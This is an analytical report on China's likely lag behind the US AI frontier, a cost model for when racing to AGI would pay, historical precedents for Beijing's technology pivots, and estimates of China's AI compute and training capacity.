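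| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general capability since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general capability | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
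| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch resampled its data many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the lag would have been six months.

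Epoch also gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and leading US companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its private tests may overstate it, since researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, criticizes both Epoch and CAISI for testing coding in a simple standard setup, without the tools that developers train their models to use.

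AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from February. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had narrowed it. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model was significantly below the latest frontier models.

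The best estimate of China's lag in 2026 seems to be four to eight months. Graylin puts it at two or three months, lower than any estimate in the table. Comparisons of open and closed models may become a worse guide to China's lag, because Chinese companies have begun to keep some of their best models closed.

### A break-even example

Racing makes sense for a follower only if avoiding a few months' delay is worth more than the money it would save by waiting. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a frontier effort costs $50 billion today, and the cost of matching it falls threefold a year. After four months, the same capability costs about $35 billion, so a country that waits saves about $15 billion, or 31 percent.

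Suppose there is some chance that this is the decisive moment, and that being late would cost the country $5 trillion. If racing would avert the whole loss, it pays once the chance exceeds 0.3 percent, because 0.3 percent of $5 trillion is $15 billion. If racing could avert only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 3 percent.

In general, racing breaks even at a probability of

p = C × (1 − r^(−t)) ÷ (a × L)

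where C is the cost of the frontier effort, r is the factor by which the cost of matching it falls each year, t is the wait in years, L is the loss from being late and a is the share of that loss that racing would avert. Changing the assumptions one or two at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | Saving from waiting | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15bn | 0.3% |
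| Cost of matching falls tenfold a year | $27bn | 0.5% |
| Wait of a year instead of four months | $33bn | 0.7% |
| Frontier effort costs $200bn | $61bn | 1.2% |
| Racing averts a tenth of the loss | $15bn | 3% |
| Loss is $500bn | $15bn | 3% |
| Loss is $500bn and racing averts a tenth of it | $15bn | 31% |

The cost of copying matters rather little to a follower, because waiting can never save more than the $50 billion that the effort costs. Even if copying were free, the original threshold would rise only to 1 percent. The size of the loss and the share of it that racing would avert matter far more, because they are the hardest numbers to estimate and reasonable people could disagree about either by a factor of ten or a hundred.

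The share of the loss that racing would avert is especially doubtful for China, because a country with much less compute than the leader could pay for a race and still come second. Racing might also cause harm. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck contest would push companies to release models without proper safety precautions. If racing added one percentage point to the chance of an accident that cost China $5 trillion, it would add $50 billion to the expected cost. If racing averted a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability would then be about 13 percent.

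The example also treats racing as a one-time expense. In practice nobody would know which year was the decisive one, so a country would have to pay the extra $15 billion every year. Over ten years that comes to about $150 billion, and racing would be worth the money only if the chance of a decisive moment during the decade exceeded 3 percent (or 30 percent, if racing averted only a tenth of the loss).

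No adviser can reliably tell a 0.3 percent chance from a 0.03 percent one, so anyone who accepts the $5 trillion figure and thinks racing would work should probably have started already. Beijing has not, which suggests that its leaders reject one of those assumptions or don't make decisions this way.

### What could break the strategy

Recursive self-improvement would change what a four-month lag means. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The table of lags gives estimates of the backward-looking gap. The two gaps are about the same when progress is steady.

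Suppose AI researchers make US progress five times as fast. A Chinese model that matches the American frontier of four months ago would then be as much as twenty months behind, measured at the old pace. That is roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those two models are 25 points apart on Epoch AI's index, about three times the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Chinese laboratories still working at the old pace would need twenty months to reach the current American frontier, and by then the Americans would be much further ahead. Copying would also be slower relative to the leader, which would make fifteen months of progress during a three-month training run.

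The fivefold speed-up is invented, like the costs above, but the mechanism behind it is plausible. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that this loop will tighten as AI models do more of the research. Epoch AI likewise expects frontier companies to benefit most, because they can run more copies of the best models. In April 2026 it thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet large, and that they would probably become large within a few years. Chinese laboratories also have plans for self-improvement, but according to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, many of these plans depend on robots and slower learning in the physical world.

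The strategy would also work less well if leaders withheld their best models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A follower can't distil a model it can't use, and it may not learn that a breakthrough is possible until long after the leader has made it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. This would make sense if Moonshot had trained it mainly on answers available to ordinary customers of US companies, which restrict help with hacking.

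But one company can't protect a lead by withholding a model if its rivals release theirs. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and Graylin cites hacking benchmarks on which the two score about equally. All the leading US companies would have to withhold their models at once to cut off distillation, and they would lose a lot of revenue.

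The most serious danger to a follower is that whoever is first gains a lasting advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models one or two years behind in the meantime, and win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. The description relies mostly on private conversations, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, but it illustrates well the assumption behind following, which is that a short delay is tolerable. That holds if China is running factories with GPT-6 while Americans use GPT-7 to answer questions. But if the American model is superintelligent and the Chinese one is not, a lead in robots and drones seems less valuable.

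### Do leads last?

Graylin rejects the idea of a decisive lead. He argues that AI has no finish line, that rivals can copy any advance in software, and that the US monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Capabilities have kept spreading. The average lags in the table are all under a year, even though American companies had far more compute and increasingly strong protection from export controls for several years.

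The nuclear comparison supports fast following less than it seems to. The Soviet Union ended the four-year American monopoly in 1949 with a crash programme, helped by spies. It did not wait for the price to fall. This is good evidence that a determined rival can catch up, but not that it can safely take its time. Four years would also be a very long lead in AI, where the best models of June 2024 were already far behind by early 2026.

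A temporary lead can still be decisive if the leader uses it in time. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Branwen asks Americans who want to race what they would do with a year of AGI supremacy. They could sabotage Chinese AI programmes by hacking, threaten air strikes, share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth until China catches up. He suspects that governments would choose something easy, and that the lead would then lapse. Graylin similarly thinks the advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless the United States was willing to launch an untested system in an all-out first strike.

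This is a good argument against racing for Washington, but it is less convincing for Beijing, where leaders would have to trust the United States not to use its advantage while it had one. Even if they thought sabotage unlikely, with losses in the trillions, a probability of a few percent could justify heavy spending, provided it would help.

Graylin also replies that adoption matters more than being first. Armies, for example, can't use a model until someone has tested it and built it into their systems. He says US military certification can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that planners of recent American operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was 20 months old. If it takes a year or more to put a model to use, a country whose models are four months behind could easily be ahead in using them. Even Anthropic, which considers model intelligence the most important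 part of the competition, accepts that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting near-frontier AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

The adoption argument works well for AI that people have to fit into hospitals, factories and armies, but less well for AI that does AI research. A laboratory can put a new model to work on its successor almost immediately, without waiting for a ministry to approve it or a factory to install it. Slow adoption therefore gives a follower the least protection against a leader whose AI is improving itself.

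### When a rational follower would switch

Before switching to racing, a rational follower would need some evidence that delay was becoming more dangerous and some reason to think racing would change the outcome, but it would not need to be sure that AGI was decisive. The lag in months is a poor guide to the danger. A lag that stayed at four months while American progress accelerated would be much more alarming than one that grew to eight months while progress was steady, because the difference in capability would be greater. Evidence that US laboratories were using much better models internally than they sold would be alarming for the same reason.

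Whether racing would help depends mostly on compute. If China could mount an effort close in size to the American one, racing might avert much of the loss, and even a low probability of a decisive moment would justify it. If China could manage only a tenth of the American compute, spending more on training might get it to AGI hardly any sooner. A follower in that position could be fully convinced that AGI is important and still do better to build chip factories first, as long as it thought it had time.

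China also couldn't wait for proof. If assembling the chips and training the model took 18 months, its leaders would have to decide that long before the decisive moment, when the evidence was weaker and sceptical advisers could still make a good case. Preparation is therefore valuable even to a government that expects never to race, because cutting the switch from 18 months to six would let it safely keep following for another year.

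## How fast has Beijing changed course on technology before?

Nobody knows whether China would need six months or 18 months to switch from following other countries to racing for AGI, but its leaders have reacted to technological shocks before. The most famous case is the nuclear and satellite effort that Chinese writers call "two bombs, one satellite". Xi still invokes it, though ChinaTalk noted in early 2025 that he had not used it to launch a push for AGI. Later cases include the 863 research programme of 1986, the long drive to build a chip industry, and the responses to the AI systems AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1.

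Four dates matter in each case: when the shock came, when top leaders first made a decision, when they first committed large resources, and when the effort produced something that worked. Leaders have often made their first decision only months after the shock, but a working result has usually come years later.

### The bomb

China's leaders were interested in nuclear weapons well before they decided to build them. Mao called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in August 1946, but *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that the Party's secret service then began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who knew about rockets and nuclear energy. In October 1954 Mao asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help. Khrushchev advised him to concentrate on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, and offered only a small research reactor.

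By then China had a more urgent reason to want the bomb. In September 1954 it had shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government on Taiwan, and the United States had responded with nuclear threats. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, Burr (2014) considers this crisis central to Mao's decision. Mao told the Politburo in 1956 that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing".

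Senior Party leaders approved a secret weapons programme, code-named 02, on 15 January 1955, about four months after the shelling. They had other considerations besides the threat. Geologists had made good progress in the search for uranium, and Mao told the meeting that China must succeed now that the Soviet Union was helping. Khrushchev needed Mao's political support in a power struggle at home, so he was willing to give more help than he would have liked.

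Resources for China's nuclear program came in stages. In April 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to supply a research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and both were working by June 1958. In October 1957 it also promised uranium enrichment equipment and a teaching model of a bomb, with blueprints. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes Chinese guidelines from July 1958, under which any other reconstruction projects "will have to take second place". If a pivot means giving something else up, China's nuclear pivot may date from 1958, more than three years after it decided to build a bomb.

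Soviet help did not last. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to regret his promises. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for the teaching model, then objected to its security. They approved an improved version but still did not send the model. The last Soviet nuclear advisers left in August 1960. Shen and Xia think the advisers' departure may have slowed the programme considerably but came too late to stop it, and may even have hardened Mao's resolve. The Defence Horizon Journal goes further and argues that Soviet aid was not decisive. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, almost ten years after the decision.

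Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, dates China's first hydrogen bomb test to 28 December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic test. That was the shortest gap among the first five nuclear powers. A full-yield test followed on 17 June 1967. The work took longer than the gap suggests, because according to Zhang, Chinese physicists began hydrogen bomb research just under seven years before the full-yield test and had already spent several years on it when China tested its first atomic bomb.

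China's public statements revealed little of this. On 31 January 1955, about two weeks after the secret meeting, the State Council passed a resolution on the peaceful use of atomic energy. American analysts knew that China wanted a bomb, but in 1963 they expected it to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. The 1964 device instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Burr explains that the analysts did not think the plant had been running long enough to supply it. China moved its resources long before it changed its public language, whereas in AI its language has so far changed first.

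### The satellite

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States followed early in 1958. The China Association for Science and Technology recounts that Mao quickly declared, "We too shall make satellites," and that the Chinese Academy of Sciences rushed to carry this out. The resulting Project 581 was supposed to put a satellite in orbit before 1 October 1959, the tenth anniversary of the People's Republic.

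The original project lasted only months. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research (2024), a US think tank, the government put it on hold in January 1959 so researchers could build expertise with sounding rockets, which carry instruments to high altitude without reaching orbit. It resumed in 1965 as Project 651, and China launched its first satellite on 24 April 1970, twelve and a half years after Sputnik.

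By the end of 1958 Mao had publicly committed China to launching a satellite, and the project had a name and a deadline less than a year away, but the launch was still more than eleven years off. The second attempt took about five years, and by then China had spent years developing missiles. Mao could start a project quickly, but China still had to develop the engineering for it.

### The 863 Program

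China's next large programme began as a reaction to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a mostly unbuilt shield against nuclear missiles that President Reagan had proposed in March 1983. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021) describes a July 1985 meeting where Chinese space officials and scientists discussed how to respond. One of them, Ren Xinmin, argued that China needed its own crewed space programme and that any delay would widen the gap with other space powers.

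On 3 March 1986 Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, received a letter from four eminent scientists. He replied two days later that officials should decide quickly. The Shanghai outlet Kankan News reports that the State Council then held seven meetings, consulted more than 200 experts and issued an outline on 18 November. The resulting programme was named 863 after the year and month of the letter. Deng's reply, a famous example of decisiveness, came three years after Reagan's speech announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative.

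As a hedge, the scientists proposed that China follow foreign advances with whatever money and people it could spare, rather than build a missile shield or enter a race. They argued that in ten or fifteen years it would be too late to start, and that other countries would not sell the most important technology. The resulting programme, prompted by an American military project, was broad and mostly civilian. It covered seven fields, with biotechnology first, which surprised biologists. Deng also told officials to combine military and civilian work but to put civilian work first.

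The budget was larger than the scientists had dared to request. One of them, Wang Ganchang, had suggested 200 million yuan a year. According to Xinmin Weekly (2019), a Shanghai magazine, leaders approved 10 billion yuan for work that they expected to take about 15 years. That is about 670 million yuan a year, or a third of one percent of all government spending in 1986. Kankan News compares the full 10 billion to a twentieth of that year's spending, which is true but misleading because the money was for many years.

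The programme may not have received all of that money. CERNET's *High-tech sector to get cash injection* (2001), a news item from China's education and research network, quotes a science ministry official who put the total over the first 15 years at 5.7 billion yuan, or 380 million a year. The two totals may not cover the same work, since 863 included defence research, which the ministry's figure might leave out. Either way, Beijing supported the research steadily but gave it nothing like the absolute priority it had given the bomb.

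The 863 Program was too broad to have a single date of success. Its plans for space led to the crewed spaceflight programme approved by the leadership in September 1992, and Kulacki and Lewis's *A Place for One's Mat* dates the first human flight to 2003. Some 40,000 scientists had taken part in 863 by 2001, and the achievement a ministry official cited was the spread of computer networks in the farm sector. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, describes a shift from keeping pace with the front-runners to leapfrogging them, but only in the plans for 2001 to 2005.

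### Chips

China's semiconductor drive is the most sobering of the older cases because it had plenty of money from early on. The government launched its national chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips. The controls therefore made an existing effort more urgent. According to ChinaTalk, the fund's third round alone was worth $47 billion. Yet Chinese laboratories were still short of advanced AI chips in 2026, twelve years after the fund began.

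One reason is that the best chips keep improving. An atomic bomb built to a 1951 design was still a formidable weapon in 1964, but a chip that would have led the world in 2014 is of little use for training a frontier model today. A country trying to catch up in chips therefore has to improve faster than the leaders for many years.

### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The AI cases are more recent, and the shocks were more like the one imminent AGI would bring. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan that July, and many people have seen it as a reaction to AlphaGo.

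The timing is consistent with AlphaGo having prompted the 2017 plan, but it is weak evidence that it did. American Affairs traces national AI policy back to the "Internet+" plan of 2015, before either AlphaGo match. The Ke Jie match came only two months before the 2017 plan, which is very little time to prepare a strategy running to 2030. AlphaGo probably strengthened the case for a plan that some officials already wanted.

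The plan was bolder than anything in the 2026 Five-Year Plan. Its goals were to build a first-mover advantage for China and to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The resources were much more modest. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says that the government spent only $300 million on its AI "megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects. A later national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), and provinces had to match some of the money. That was a large sum, but it was for the AI industry in general.

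OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Politburo's sentence on tongyong rengong zhineng came five months later. Companies moved faster, but the state slowed their chatbots down as well as encouraging them. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, then had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules on generative AI and grant a licence before it could open the service to the public.

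The Politburo's phrase also turned out to mean less than it might have. Chinese official media often explain a new phrase from the leadership after it appears. A couple of months after the meeting, a People's Daily article cited the phrase and distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task and which it described as being at an early stage. ChinaTalk's Believer objects that everyone was talking about AGI in the spring of 2023, so the Politburo must at least have discussed machines with human-level intelligence. That seems plausible, but lower-level officials had to act on the phrase as the Party explained it.

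The industry ministry's call for clusters of just 1,024 processors fits that explanation, because someone would presumably have corrected the ministry if the leadership had wanted a crash programme.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was a different sort of shock because it was a Chinese success. Within weeks the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. In April the Politburo devoted a whole study session to AI, which had received only a sentence in a meeting summary after ChatGPT's release. The Jamestown Foundation describes the session as Xi's first major intervention on the subject since a similar session in October 2018.

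The government's next steps mostly concerned applications. Liang and Li reportedly discussed the annual Government Work Report. The government then used the report to repeat the previous year's promise of AI+ and to call for wide use of large models and for phones and computers with AI. At the meeting with Xi, the best seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Companies soon built DeepSeek's models into products ranging from WeChat to air conditioners.

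The Bank of China announced its trillion-yuan AI programme in the same month that R1 came out, so it had almost certainly started planning the programme before R1's release rather than in response to it. Alibaba's promise to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years is more likely to have been a response. But that was a company's money rather than the state's, and at $17.5 billion a year it was less than a quarter of Amazon's capital investment in 2024.

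The state's reaction to ChatGPT contributed little to R1, China's best-known AI achievement of those years. DeepSeek, a private company that wanted to build AGI, developed R1 without a national mobilisation. It had no outside investors and relied entirely on its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer.

### Is AGI like the bomb?

These cases almost certainly make China look faster and more successful than it usually is. People remember the bomb and the satellite because they worked, and Deng's reply because it was quick. Scientists whose letters went unanswered are much harder to find. Much of what is public about 863 also comes from Chinese state media and ministries, which tend to present it as a story of foresight. Even Project 581 might be forgotten if China had never launched a satellite. A fair sample would include many more projects that leaders announced and then dropped.

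On the other hand, the older cases may understate how quickly China could move on AI. In 1955 it had to find uranium, train physicists and build a nuclear industry almost from scratch. Today it has laboratories four to eight months behind the American frontier, and it could begin a large training run as soon as it had gathered the chips. Past delays are therefore a better guide to how quickly China could make more advanced chips than to how quickly it could use the ones it has.

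China also had instructions for building an atomic bomb. Soviet specialists lectured on the parts of the 1951 design, although Moscow refused to share a more advanced one. Chinese leaders knew that a bomb was possible and roughly what it required, and a test would show beyond doubt whether they had succeeded. They would have no such certainty about AGI if nobody had built it yet. They could spend years and enormous sums on larger language models only to find that AGI required something else, and they might not agree on whether they had reached it.

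If an American company had already built AGI, the hydrogen bomb would be a closer comparison. Chinese physicists knew that other countries had built one, but Zhang describes how they had so few details that they searched foreign newspapers for clues. They still succeeded in under seven years. A Chinese laboratory trying to match an American AGI would probably have much more information.

The biggest difference with AGI may be how much being late matters. China tested its first atomic bomb 19 years after the United States, but the bomb still gave Mao much of what he wanted, because even a small arsenal can deter an attack. If the first country to reach AGI gained a lasting advantage, a response as successful as the nuclear programme could still come far too late.

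Chinese leaders have usually reacted within about half a year of a shock, though they took 16 months after AlphaGo and three years after Reagan's speech. If American laboratories seemed close to AGI, a Politburo statement within six months would be unsurprising and weak evidence of a pivot. In the table, the times in brackets run from the trigger, or from 2014 for chips.

| Case | Trigger | First high-level decision | First large resources | Result |
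|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Taiwan Strait crisis, September 1954 | Secret approval, January 1955 (4 months) | Soviet reactor deal, April 1955; priority over other projects, July 1958 | Atomic test, October 1964 (10 years); full-yield hydrogen bomb, June 1967 (13 years) |
| Satellite | Sputnik, October 1957 | Mao's call for a satellite, 1958 (within months) | Project 581, on hold from January 1959; Project 651 from 1965 | Launch, April 1970 (12.5 years) |
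| 863 Program | Strategic Defense Initiative, March 1983 | Deng's reply, March 1986 (3 years) | 10 billion yuan approved in 1986 | Broad research gains; first human spaceflight, 2003 (20 years) |
| Chips | No single shock; US controls added urgency from 2022 | Big Fund, 2014 | Big Fund, 2014; $47 billion in the third round | Advanced AI chips still scarce in 2026 (12 years) |
| AlphaGo | Lee Sedol match, March 2016 | National AI plan, July 2017 (16 months) | $300 million for small projects | No major system clearly due to the plan |
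| ChatGPT | Release, November 2022 | Politburo statement, April 2023 (5 months) | None found nationally; ministry sought 1,024-processor clusters | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 (26 months), with private money |
| DeepSeek R1 | Release, January 2025 | Politburo study session, April 2025 (3 months) | Alibaba's 380 billion yuan over three years | Rapid adoption; no central AGI project |

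## How quickly could China concentrate its computing power?

Reassigning the chips already in Chinese data centres would be the fastest part of a pivot, and Beijing could begin within weeks. Building new clusters, including their buildings and power supply, takes from a few months to about two years. Making better chips takes several years, because China first needs more chip factories, more high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data) and its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

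### How much compute China has

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in early 2026 that China had access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Origin of the compute | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
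|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the Chinese-made total. The count of legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies. Smuggling is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of one alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

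A second ChinaTalk estimate worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need and also reached 2.8 million H100e. Its author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A reader of the first estimate cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit arithmetic, or half that if they counted 8-bit arithmetic, which chips do about twice as fast. The larger figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips on Chinese soil.

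Beijing could reassign those 1.8 million by order, but foreign companies own much of the compute that Chinese firms rent, and Washington could cut it off. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much of this rented compute there is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US rules generally permitted such rentals. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, reports that on 31 May the United States extended its licensing rules to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country. That would stop Chinese companies from buying new chips for sites in Malaysia or Singapore, though not necessarily from renting chips that others own.

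The United States has roughly five to seven times as much compute as China. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an older Epoch estimate of 70 and 15 percent, and a RAND estimate that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be tenfold.

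Comparisons with single companies are more useful for judging what pooling could achieve. Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. If Beijing had given every chip in China to one laboratory at that point, it would have been about as well equipped as the largest American laboratories, but China would have had only one laboratory of that size.

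New chips are widening the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, about 25 times as much. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. An estimate of China's stock from early 2026 is therefore already out of date, and China's share of the world total will probably fall unless it imports more chips.

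### Why a national total is not a training cluster

During training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates, so a slow or broken machine can delay all the others. The chips need to be of the same kind, close together and connected by a fast network. Most of China's chips don't meet those conditions.

Tao reports that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, with technology companies and state-owned enterprises in the lead. One of the larger sites is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images to estimate that the campus had 81,000 H100e in operation by August 2026. This is less than 5 percent of the compute that ChinaTalk counted inside China, and 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

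Chips from different makers are also hard to combine. Those from Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and other Chinese companies use different software, communication systems and number formats (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). Chinese platforms can send separate jobs to different kinds of chip, but there is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips.

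Distance makes it harder to pool chips. An Nvidia chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to other chips in its rack but only 100 gigabytes a second beyond it, and links between cities provide far less capacity per chip. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, repeats a claim that a new Chinese network joins 40 cities with 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. If that were true for training large models, it would remove one of the main obstacles to pooling. But the claim needs independent confirmation, and a network can move files between cities efficiently without being fast enough for training.

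The software for Chinese chips is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as buggy, badly documented and unstable. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded open models in May 2026 and found that Zhipu was the only notable laboratory to have disclosed training on Ascend.

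Meituan, a food-delivery company, has since provided the best counterexample. In June 2026 it announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham considers the claim technically feasible and thinks the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs or similar. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier point in the training run, but nobody can verify this independently. The model performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. Still, the run used about eight times as many chips as the roughly 6,000-chip Ascend run that Cunningham uses as an efficiency benchmark, and Meituan did it without a national project.

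Most existing chips are also busy. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paid services process 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. A fleet of 16,000 Ascend chips could handle about 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to DeepSeek's smaller model, so moving such a fleet to training could leave DeepSeek unable to serve its customers. Moving chips to training across the country would affect the hospitals, factories and offices that AI+ is supposed to equip.

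Some of that disruption would achieve very little, because many of China's chips are specialised for serving users. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States banned them in April 2025. The H20 has high memory bandwidth, which makes it good at answering users, but only about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200. Together, the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 224,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 output, or 750,000 chips, to be the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei designed for reading prompts and which probably uses slower memory because high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

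Chips that are poor at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, can be useful in later stages. Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating possible answers, which separate copies of a model can do on different hardware in different cities. These chips can also produce synthetic data and run small experiments. Beijing could therefore use a good deal of its scattered compute for AGI without building one giant machine, and it could use more if reinforcement learning keeps taking a larger share of the work.

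If a laboratory already uses Huawei's Ascend chips in a large cluster, an order to reassign chips might take only weeks to carry out. A laboratory that had to move its software from Nvidia chips to Ascends would probably need months. DeepSeek's experience with R2 suggests that the move can fail even with Huawei's help.

### What a pooled cluster could train

The size of a training run is easy to estimate:

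training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds

If Beijing gathered 300,000 chips, each capable of 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, and ran them for 100 days at 30 percent utilisation, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

These inputs are realistic. The speed is roughly that of Huawei's Ascend 910C in 16-bit arithmetic. Cunningham notes the 910C does not natively support FP8, the faster 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses for training, so 16-bit speeds are the safer assumption. The 30 percent figure comes from Huawei's own report of a well-tuned run on about 6,000 chips, and a much larger cluster might do worse. The formula also leaves out time lost to failures and restarts. Cunningham assumes a big Ascend cluster makes progress only 40 to 75 percent of the time.

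| Hypothetical 100-day run in China | Without lost time (FLOP) | With lost time (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 chips, as above | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.5–4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| All of Horinger as of August 2026 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.8–1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| All 650,000 Ascend 910Cs counted by ChinaTalk | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 5–10 × 10²⁶ |
| All 1.8 million H100e on Chinese soil | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.8–3.5 × 10²⁷ |

These would be enormous runs by Chinese standards. Cunningham puts Meituan's LongCat at about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used, so he used Meituan's figure. The run on 300,000 chips would use roughly 10 to 20 times as much compute as K3, after allowing for lost time.

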